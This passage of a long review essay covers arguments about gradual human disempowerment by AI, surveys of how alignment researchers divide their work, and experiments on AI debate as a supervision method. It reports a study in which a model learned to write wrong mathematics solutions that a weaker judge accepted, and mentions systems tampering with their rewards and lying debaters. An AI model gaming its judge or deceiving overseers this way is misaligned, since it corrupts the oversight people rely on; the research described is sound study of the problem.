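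The difficulty is that nobody knows where the threshold lies or how to measure the distance to it. Many societies have survived wars, epidemics and economic collapse. A list of harms that could combine doesn't show how likely they are to do so.

### Obedient to whom?

David Krueger, a computer scientist who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a shorter argument in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). He asked the audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would immediately exploit loopholes that nobody is clever enough to exploit today, and existing laws and norms would probably fail. Then he asked what would happen if only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up that much smarter. AI systems that obey their users would resemble the first case, which he compares to anarchy, and systems that obey their developer would resemble the second,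 an extreme concentration of power.

Developers could also build systems that obey users within limits set by law, much as banks serve their customers but must report suspicious payments. Krueger himself allowed that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. But someone still has to design and enforce the legal limits, and making AI more obedient won't do that.

Krueger adds that partial success at alignment could be worse than failure. Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that ignores instructions. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it is safe, and he calls this interval the "ditch of danger". He imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but almost none of this harm falls on the developer, so the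 market provides little reason to hold back.

### Aligning institutions as well

If the risk comes from institutions, one response is to align them at the same time as AI systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes aligning both with what people value. Its authors include Gabriel, Kasirzadeh and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Social media shows how an AI system can do what it is told and still fail its users. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system records how long she scrolls, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a cruder version of what she wanted, and the last doesn't distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling. Shared goals can also disappear. When politicians compare schools by test scores, parents and voters end up arguing about how to raise the scores rather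 than how to bring up creative citizens. Elections and regulation also take years to correct mistakes that technology companies can make in weeks.

The proposed remedy is to represent values in a richer form that survives these steps. An assistant might work out that a user who asks about her health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life, and pass that on to the other systems that serve her. The paper lists five applications, including negotiation between AI agents, new economic mechanisms and democratic regulation. It also acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

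Better information would help institutions that already want to serve people but can't tell what they want, as might be true of a public library, but it would help less with institutions that profit from ignoring them. A social media company could know that a user wants real friendship and still earn more from her scrolling, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could understand their values in detail and still ignore them. Preventing gradual disempowerment would therefore depend mostly on the new economic mechanisms and regulators. Judging whether these could succeed would require an explanation of why powerful companies and governments would accept them.

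### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for writing as if technology advanced by itself and society slid towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also resist what they dislike, and they respond to beliefs as much as to facts. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could produce strikes, new political parties or bans.

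A small calculation shows how much this omission matters. Suppose AI adds 5 points of damage to a society every year. Without any repair, the damage reaches 40 points in 8 years and 60 in 12. Now suppose people repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. It then grows more and more slowly and never exceeds

5 / 0.1 = 50

A society with a collapse threshold of 60 points would survive, while one with a threshold of 40 would still collapse, but in year 16 instead of year 8. So resistance may prevent the disaster or only delay it, depending on how fast people repair damage and how much they can bear. Neither scenario includes estimates of these.

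Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, but argued that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests early. These are good reasons to think resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. Resistance is most likely to work early, while governments still need people. Jedlička's view isn't reassuring either, because he thinks the fear of powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict before such AI exists. Both sides make claims about how societies behave, so more research on the AI systems alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

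### Copying the winning strategy

If each person had an AI adviser that was really on her side, it could warn her that she was losing influence and suggest what to do, such as buying shares, joining a lobby group or voting for a party that would keep human judges. Christiano (2019) stated a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much.

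The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano made this assumption for the sake of argument, and he and his readers found many ways it could be false. For it to hold, engineers would have to be able to build AI for complicated human aims about as easily as for simple, measurable ones such as profit, and people would have to coordinate around both kinds of aim equally well. Humans also have weaknesses that machines may not share. They need food and clean air, and a persuasive machine might talk them out of their goals. Someone who doesn't mind if the world is ruined can also use threats to extract concessions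 from those who do.

Wei Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's wishes will also respect her mistakes. For example, if she tells it to start a car company when she should be protecting her savings, it will help her start the company. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader instructions, such as to make her money and keep her in control of it. Dai replied that this stretched the idea, because Christiano had seemed to describe safe systems as following narrow wishes, while a competitive system has to follow very broad ones. Christiano then clarified that he meant what the user would prefer on reflection. This brings back the problem of how to idealise people, which coherent extrapolated volition also faced.

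It also matters whether a human disadvantage occurs once or continues. Suppose people control 99 units of resources and unaligned systems control 1. If people care less about the distant future and waste half of theirs at the start, they still have about 98% of the total, which is the sort of loss Christiano thought bearable. But if their resources grow by 3% a year while the others' grow by 5%, the two are equal after

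ln 99 / ln(1.05 / 1.03) ≈ 239 years

and people fall behind after that. Carlsmith has worried about something like this continuing disadvantage. In a talk about a world where engineers have solved technical alignment, he asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth for its own sake. People who spend resources on beauty or on preventing suffering have less left to invest.

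The assumption has a further limit that matters for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because aligned advisers would protect a group in proportion to the resources it already has. A worker whose only asset is her labour could receive excellent advice and still have nothing to invest once nobody wants her labour. Aligned advisers would help most if people got them, together with shares or secure political rights, before they lost their bargaining power.

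### Law instead of values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems value. He set out this view in an October 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among the main pieces in Hanson's long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson had asked his students what robots they would like in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop he attended the same week were willing to accept impressive robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

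Hanson compares the choice to picking a country to move to. Emigrants would look for prosperity, affordable goods and protection from theft and violence. Few would look for a country of short and sickly people, or consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as people, he wants them to be law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be like retirees living abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live well on their savings if the robots respected property. He argues that the best protection is for robots to use the same law among themselves as with people, because they would then have their own reasons to keep it.

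This is an advantage over trying to give every system the right values, because people already live safely among strangers whose values they know little about. Hanson's reason for expecting robots to keep the law doesn't require them to care about us either. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that laws survive only as long as somebody with power wants them to. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, and governments no longer need their citizens, the rules could change legally. They cite Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights.

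Hanson's reliance on shared law is the weakest part of his case, because a law can protect trade among the powerful and exclude everyone else. Courts in the American South reliably enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating the enslaved as property. Hanson also remarks in his post that people don't much like wild animals, which follow no laws and are hard to form productive relations with. The comparison is awkward for his case, because people with nothing to offer vastly more capable machines might be in a similar position even if they obeyed every law.

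Even if everyone obeyed it, property law would protect only what people own. Hanson's retiree has savings, but someone who has lived on her wages owns little, and if the price of food rises quickly enough, she can go hungry without anyone stealing from her. She would need a right to an income, and therefore a government willing to pay it.

### The historical evidence

The history of automation is good evidence about what happens when machines take over some tasks, but it is little evidence about systems that could do nearly every job. A review in Reason, an American magazine, objected to Martin Ford's warnings about automation by pointing out that, for centuries, workers who lost jobs to machines have found other jobs. The steady 60% share of income going to workers in the United States is consistent with this. But earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic,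 and people remained better than any machine at many others.

The best evidence on governments comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Political scientists have found that such governments can become less dependent on public consent and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This is the effect that Kulveit and colleagues predict. But many of these states differ from their neighbours in other ways too, so oil may not explain all of it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall and that it helps to have them beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that educated their people and later became democracies, but these are only two cases, and both countries could have changed for other reasons.

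Two historical examples are relevant to Hanson's advice. During the industrial revolution, England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. Beren Millidge, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues mention, uses this case to argue that owning capital won't keep people in power. But many of the aristocrats kept their estates and lived comfortably, which is close to what Hanson promises. Native Americans fared worse, because the United States broke many of its treaties with them when settlers wanted the land. Both groups had legal claims, but only the aristocrats had seats in Parliament and relatives among the judges, so political influence probably mattered more than having a legal claim.

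Retired people today are some evidence that people can be safe without working. They vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them are often their children and expect to retire one day too. AI systems would have neither family ties nor future retirement as a reason to look after humans. All the governments in these examples, including the oil states, also relied on human soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. History gives fair support to the claim that governments treat people worse when they need them less, but it contains no case of a government that needed nobody.

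## How researchers divide the work, and why

Several of the arguments so far imply that people who train and test AI systems should work closely with people who study institutions and values. To find out how closely the two groups work together, researchers have reviewed published papers and mapped who co-authors with whom. Each review covers a different part of the field.

### Aligned to what?

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, asked what alignment researchers want AI systems to be aligned to. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computers and human language, from 2022 to August 2025. Of its 37,260 entries, 34,135 had English abstracts, and 1,089 of these contained at least two of seven keywords such as "moral", "value" and "feedback". After the researchers removed groups of papers on other topics, three master's students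 read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790. They judged that 497 were about alignment and 291 of those had a social side. The researchers excluded ten of the 291 because they involved more than text, leaving 281.

The students also labelled each paper by its alignment target. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, about a quarter, because the abstract did not make the target clear. Safety was next with 62 papers, then culture with 33. Only six papers concerned politics and one concerned law.

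A paper with a vague abstract can still be precise in the full text, so 69 is probably too high. Dönmez and Falenska read some papers more closely, including all those explicitly about values, morals or culture, and concluded that researchers rarely justify their design choices by any theory. By a rough count of the papers they cite from this explicit group, about 24 use an established theory, such as Schwartz's theory of human values, another 8 adapt one or make up their own definition, and 34 don't define their terms precisely. So roughly a third of the researchers who write explicitly about values do draw on social science. The complaint better fits the 75 papers on training systems from people's preferences, where values mostly enter indirectly, through ratings.

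Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to state which behaviour they want, for whom, and on what grounds. They acknowledge that social science can clarify what a value or a norm is but can't determine which values a system should follow. Researchers could therefore follow all of this advice without consulting a moral philosopher.

A review's findings also depend on which papers it includes. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, selected 172 papers published up to November 2023. They concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines that requires balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. They kept only papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed its difficulties, so their review can't show how many researchers skip the definition. They also set aside papers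 mainly about governance before reading 85 of the rest in full, and a single person sorted the passages into themes. The review is evidence of some integration, because it shows that some computer scientists think about politics, but it doesn't show how many do.

### Ninety-four papers on human values

The most critical of these reviews is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues published in August 2026. They started from four influential papers, mostly about training with human feedback, and found 576 papers that cite them. They ranked these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and had at least two people read each of the 94 they kept.

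| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does not say whose values | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. It can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so 0.22 for the first finding is less bad than it looks. But the readers agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as unchanging, so we can learn very little from the 53%.

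The choice of starting papers is a bigger problem, because a search that begins with the papers that established reinforcement learning from human feedback will mostly find researchers who use preferences. The 82% is good evidence about people who use this method but weaker evidence about everyone else in alignment.

Smart and colleagues treat the missing definitions as a failure to face the question, but some researchers had considered it and decided to leave it for later, a choice that is itself open to criticism. In a 2023 OpenAI paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Burns and colleagues assumed that nobody has to solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. In an earlier OpenAI paper, Ouyang and colleagues said plainly that their method matched a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly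 the company's own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

Many safety researchers work on problems whose goals hardly anyone disputes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches completed in November 2023. It sorted them by the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred or when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards, and included the few papers directly about extinction.

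Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will drive away researchers who care about safety but don't share that fear. An engineer who makes a classifier work on blurred pictures doesn't need much political theory. If most safety work were like this, it would make sense for most of the field to work in parallel with political theorists.

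However, their search included AI papers with any word beginning with "robust", and robustness to noise is a standard topic in machine learning. That probably helps explain why the largest group is so large. They also left out most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and all discussions on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Critch's posts, Wei Dai's objections and Ngo's talk all appeared on such forums. A review of journals and conferences will therefore miss much of the social and political thinking done by people worried about extinction.

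### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also looked for a division, by counting collaborations. From the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety (which for them includes reliability, oversight of powerful systems and extinction) or AI ethics (fairness, accountability and harms to people today). They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

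This makes the camps sound more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller classed an author as mixed if her papers contained keywords from both lists. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% purely safety and 22% purely ethics. But there seems to be no mixed group in the calculation behind the 83.1%. They also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher, stayed within the camp. For every collaboration between the camps, that implies about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so the share within camps is

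(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the published total exactly, so no authors are left over to form a third group. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the camp they leaned towards. If so, about half the people counted in the figure had written on both subjects.

Co-authors' labels will also tend to match because the papers they wrote together help determine both labels. This would happen even if neither cared which camp the other belonged to. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it.

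They also argue that the two fields depend on a small number of people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators, as is common in research networks. Safety and ethics researchers were still somewhat less connected than under random labels, with chains of up to five steps linking 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

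Safety and ethics researchers probably collaborate less than they could, but some do work together. Counting co-authored papers doesn't measure whether they read each other's work. Most people in the "ethics" camp publish at computer science conferences. The count leaves out political philosophers who write for philosophy journals, and their absence matters most for some of the arguments about legitimacy.

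### A community with its own institutions

One explanation for the division is that people worried about extinction built their own ways of finding recruits and exchanging ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes four ways this community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

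The field could narrow without anyone intending it. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that shares the forum's concerns, and enter a competition whose judges post on the same forum. She might never meet a political scientist, even if she has nothing against political science. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that this community's proposals had converged on a narrow set of technical solutions that don't engage with outside work.

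This account is better at explaining how ideas spread than why those particular ideas won. The forums also carried the strongest criticisms of purely technical work, so they can't have kept social questions out altogether. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, these researchers shed the baggage of academia by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. Forum users can correct an error within days, as happened with Ngo's figures for economic growth, but only after people have read the error.

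Defenders of the division can also point to the ordinary benefits of specialisation. Someone who can design a good training experiment has usually spent years learning how, and months spent on constitutional law would take her away from work that few others can do. This is a strong argument as long as somebody later combines the specialists' work. Smart and colleagues doubt that anybody does, and complain that alignment researchers leave questions of value to be "taken up by others (if at all)".

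When specialists divide the work, they can each do their part well and still leave the choice of values unexamined. For example, the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them because Anthropic claims that Constitutional AI is aligned with values, although nobody had evaluated the method independently. The engineers may have thought politicians should choose the values, while the politicians may have thought the engineers already had.

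### Keeping politics out

The community also has a norm against politics, which many trace to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". He complained about a standard exercise in AI that asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The exercise tests reasoning from conflicting generalisations, but a Republican student may feel insulted and stop thinking about logic. Yudkowsky argued that people treat political arguments like soldiers, defending every one on their own side and attacking every one on the other. He advised writers who want to teach reasoning to avoid examples from current politics if they can.

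This is good advice about examples, but it is narrower than the norm people took from it. Yudkowsky did not say that nobody should think about politics, and his argument gives no reason to avoid studying how regulators behave or who has the right to give an AI system orders. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a highly political proposal for an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI.

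The best defence of the norm is that it helps keep AI risk from becoming a partisan issue. In the United States, opinion on climate change came to follow party lines, and a politician's view of a carbon tax now often depends more on her party than on the tax. If one party became known for worrying about AI, the other might reject safety tests it would otherwise have accepted. Researchers might also start to judge evidence by which side it helped. When Ngo urged this community to think more about politics, part of the discussion became an argument about Elon Musk and the left, which is slight evidence for the worry.

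But avoiding politics has drawbacks too. People who rarely discuss politics get little practice at it, and they may mistake their own political assumptions for common sense. Someone who thinks her views are merely technical might not notice that a plan to give one agency control over all large AI systems would alarm people who distrust governments.

By 2026 researchers can hardly keep their work away from governments. The British government tests new models and funds alignment research through a £15 million programme. Researchers now mostly disagree about how to take part. A cautious researcher might publish test results, explain them to any party that asks, and endorse nobody. Ngo's call for sociopolitical thinking goes further. Smart and colleagues are harsher and argue, citing earlier critics, that the technical focus, together with talk of AI as a threat to human survival, helps companies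 evade responsibility for what they build and sell.

This accusation is partly true, because a company would usually rather announce a fault in a model than in its management. But it can't be true of technical work in general. The break-in at Hugging Face had causes in the agents as well as in OpenAI, and an investigator who looked only at the company would have missed something its managers needed to fix.

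The cautious approach also has a problem, because even researchers who endorse no party can't always avoid taking a position. If a legislator asks whether a model is safe enough to release, the answer depends on how much risk the public should bear and who should decide that. A researcher can give only the probabilities, but the legislator may then get an answer from the company, which has an interest in releasing the model.

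### Problems that researchers can solve

Researchers also choose problems on which they can make visible progress. If a new training method cuts the success rate of attacks on a model from 30% to 10%, other people can repeat the test and try to improve on the result. No comparable test shows whether a company has the right to set a rule, so a young researcher who needs results within two years has an obvious reason to study attacks instead.

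Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers, which they call the scoping argument. Critics of AI often ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model or its training. An engineer told to make the housing system "just" learns little about what to do, but one told to equalise the rates at which groups return to homelessness can start work. Clear standards also make failure easier to see, which helps in a field where people could fool themselves for years.

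Technical researchers don't always meet this standard themselves, as the 69 papers with no clear target suggest. A precise number may also measure the wrong thing. In a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues examined tests meant to measure safety and found that scores on many of them rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making the model more capable.

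Researchers who want quick results can even end up leaving out the people whose values are at issue. Smart and colleagues found researchers who replaced human raters with language models because they considered people expensive, slow or unreliable about their own preferences. This makes experiments much easier to run and may do little harm when the question is whether an answer contains a factual error, but it is harder to defend when the question is what people value. Smart and colleagues worry that such shortcuts will become standard practice before anyone examines them. Many of the papers they read already rely on Anthropic's formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, or on the accompanying data, usually without discussing whether it suits the purpose.

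It matters, then, whether researchers who postpone the hard question make clear that it is still unanswered. The Ouyang paper did so by saying whose preferences it had used. A later team that reuses such data and calls the result "human values" treats the question as settled without having answered it.

### Distrust, and the values behind the study of extinction

Some of the separation comes from mutual suspicion. Many researchers who study present harms accept what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already hurts, many of them in marginalised groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe the resulting atmosphere as divisive and sometimes unhealthy. Researchers who accept the distraction argument are unlikely to collaborate with those who study future catastrophes.

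How good the argument is depends on where the money would otherwise go. If nobody worked on AI, a donor who wants to prevent extinction might give to pandemic research instead, and people harmed by biased software would gain nothing. Legislators' time is a better example of something both groups need, because a committee that spends a year on one bill may not get to the next. Roytburg and Miller don't try to establish where the resources would otherwise go, and counting co-authors couldn't show it.

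Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk themselves, made a deeper criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, rests on a moral outlook that few people share. That outlook has three parts: the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that a better world is one with more total welfare, and the view that the far future matters more than almost anything else. Some scholars define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, so these values affect what counts as a catastrophe.

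Humanity might live comfortably on Earth for another million years without building superhuman AI or settling another planet. Most people would probably call this a great success, but someone who measures our potential by the number of happy lives that could fill the galaxy would have to call it a disaster. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp also feared that a small group with unusual values might recommend dangerous measures, such as far-reaching surveillance, in everyone's name.

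Defenders can reply that nobody needs this outlook to oppose human extinction. Someone who cares only about her children has reason enough to worry about a machine that might kill them. This reply works well for extinction and for most research on preventing it, but less well for the other outcomes that researchers call existential, such as a permanent loss of human influence or a future that falls far short of what it could have been. For those outcomes, someone has to decide how much loss would be a catastrophe.

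Cremer and Kemp wanted scholars to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how extinction might happen, draw on established methods of risk assessment, and let a much wider public take part in deciding what to do. They did not conclude that moral theory must come first, or that researchers should mix it into everything they do. Their proposal is also a division of labour, but it requires each side to say openly which questions it leaves to the other. A researcher who followed their advice could study how AI might kill everyone without first deciding how good the lost future would have been.

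## What joint work has produced

Cremer and Kemp wanted a more open division of labour. Others have tried working together instead, mostly in experiments on how people judge what AI systems tell them, and inside AI companies that employ philosophers.

### People in place of machines

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, made the case for the experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They started from the fact that developers train AI systems on human judgements. People have biases and often lack expert knowledge, so the result depends on whom the developers ask and how they put the question. A better algorithm won't reveal how people reason, so someone has to run experiments on people. The argument is weaker where a program can check the answers, which it can't do for questions such as whom to house first.

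One example is a training method called debate. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and then argue, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The winner gets the reward. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge can follow this exchange without having known any of it beforehand. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that systems trained to win will learn to tell the truth.

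Whether that hope is justified depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who gives up a prejudice when someone points it out would reach better verdicts than she could alone, but one who enjoys having her prejudice confirmed would train the systems to confirm it. Irving and Askell did not know which kind of judge most people are.

No AI system of 2019 could argue well in ordinary language, so the researchers proposed having people debate instead. In one informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a dog or a cat that the judge could not see, and one debater lied about which animal it showed. Each could draw rectangles to support a claim, and at the end could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. In another trial, on a question in theoretical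 computer science, the judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater did not realize this. The researchers then let judges ask questions throughout the debate.

These trials were small, but they revealed a flaw in the method before any machine could use it. When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

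### Do judges find the truth?

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran the all-human version properly. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued over a hard question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the passages they chose to quote. For comparison, other judges heard a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge's score was

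S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer when she stopped and t is the number of times she had asked for another round. If another round would raise p from 80% to 90%, she gains 0.17 for a cost of 0.05 and should ask for it. If it would raise p only to 82%, she gains less than 0.04 and should stop. The score also punishes false confidence, since a judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1% loses more than six points.

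Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two methods. They suspect that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The judges' mistakes partly support this. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and a more skilled debater would do so less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after hearing a single human adviser, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would hide it better. However, the researchers added the single-adviser sessions only partway through the study, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

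*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject they already had opinions about, unlike the stories in that study. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had GPT-4o argue about factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. A single AI adviser changed the minds of 75% of mistaken judges when it was right, but also of 51% of correct judges when it was wrong. Debate did better overall, but among the sceptics its advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

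The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), divided 507 people among five conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated technologies that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft.

| Study | Debaters | Judges right, debate | Judges right, single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
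| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.25% before, 48.75% after |

All three rows favour debate, but the last is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who saw debates began below 50% on questions with two possible answers, so they could have improved by guessing at random. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are so small that a final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. A score of 57.6% is also poor for anyone overseeing a system that could do serious damage.

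Irving and Askell had also asked whether several judges would do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of the same judges' answers, so another team should check them with new judges.

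A company might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper, but debate can make them less accurate. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that had tested debate only on people would therefore not know whether it worked with its own automated judge.

### From the experiment to training

The experiments described so far tested debate as a way to inform a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers used debate to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without debate, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act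 as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers, which developers would not have for harder questions, gave 77.3%. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. A gain of two points is small, but the accuracy also lasted through many more steps of training instead of declining. This matters when nobody has the true answers and so nobody can tell when to stop.

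The method worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials, the critic won nearly every argument because long criticisms swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though a critic with a complicated objection may need more. Irving and Askell asked in 2019 which restrictions make a debate easier to judge, and a word limit is one answer, at least for an AI judge. Finding out whether the same limit suits human judges would take another experiment.

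This is fairly good evidence for a narrow kind of integration. The researchers needed methods from experimental psychology but had little need for theories of the state or of justice. They also chose questions with known answers, because otherwise they could not have counted the mistakes. On a moral question, an experiment can show that a debate changed people's views, but not that their new views are better.

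Irving and Askell suggested a partial solution to this problem. In an earlier study, economists sent employers job applications that were identical except for names that sounded white or African American, and the names affected who got a reply. Nobody knows which applicant deserves the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. A housing agency could similarly change only the race on an application and see whether hearing arguments for both sides makes its staff's rankings more consistent.

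### Philosophers at the companies

Askell moved to Anthropic in 2021. According to the Observer, she co-wrote the constitution for the company's Claude models and leads the team that works on their personality. Anthropic published the latest version, about 80 pages long, on 21 January 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a report from The Economist, lists Immanuel Kant, Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the sources for Anthropic's constitutions.

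The same report sorts companies by moral theory. Deontologists like Kant hold that some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The report says that Anthropic's constitution contains many deontological rules, while OpenAI's and Google's models lean more towards consequentialism. Its evidence for Google is a sentence about benefits that "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", which is weak evidence because a company could say this without being consequentialist.

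A strict rule against lying, unlike a penalty, doesn't let honesty be traded against other goals, but it creates its own difficulties. In the KALW radio interview *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote the report, pointed out that a lie could save a life. Someone has to decide in advance whether the rule allows exceptions and, if so, how the model should recognise them.

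Sutherland couldn't get good numbers on how many philosophers the companies employ, though Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, calls the departures from university departments a "haemorrhaging". Sutherland thought those hired held fairly senior posts and were writing the constitutions and principles themselves.

Their effect on the models is also uncertain. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, attributes an industry-wide fall in invented facts to efforts to make models less overconfident. He may be right, but companies made many other changes over the same years. Sutherland sees Kant's influence in how often Claude mentions honesty, but this is weak evidence because a model can mention honesty often and still mislead people. The head of Inflection AI says that strict rules help its chatbot, Pi, identify users who may hurt themselves, but he has a commercial interest in promoting Pi.

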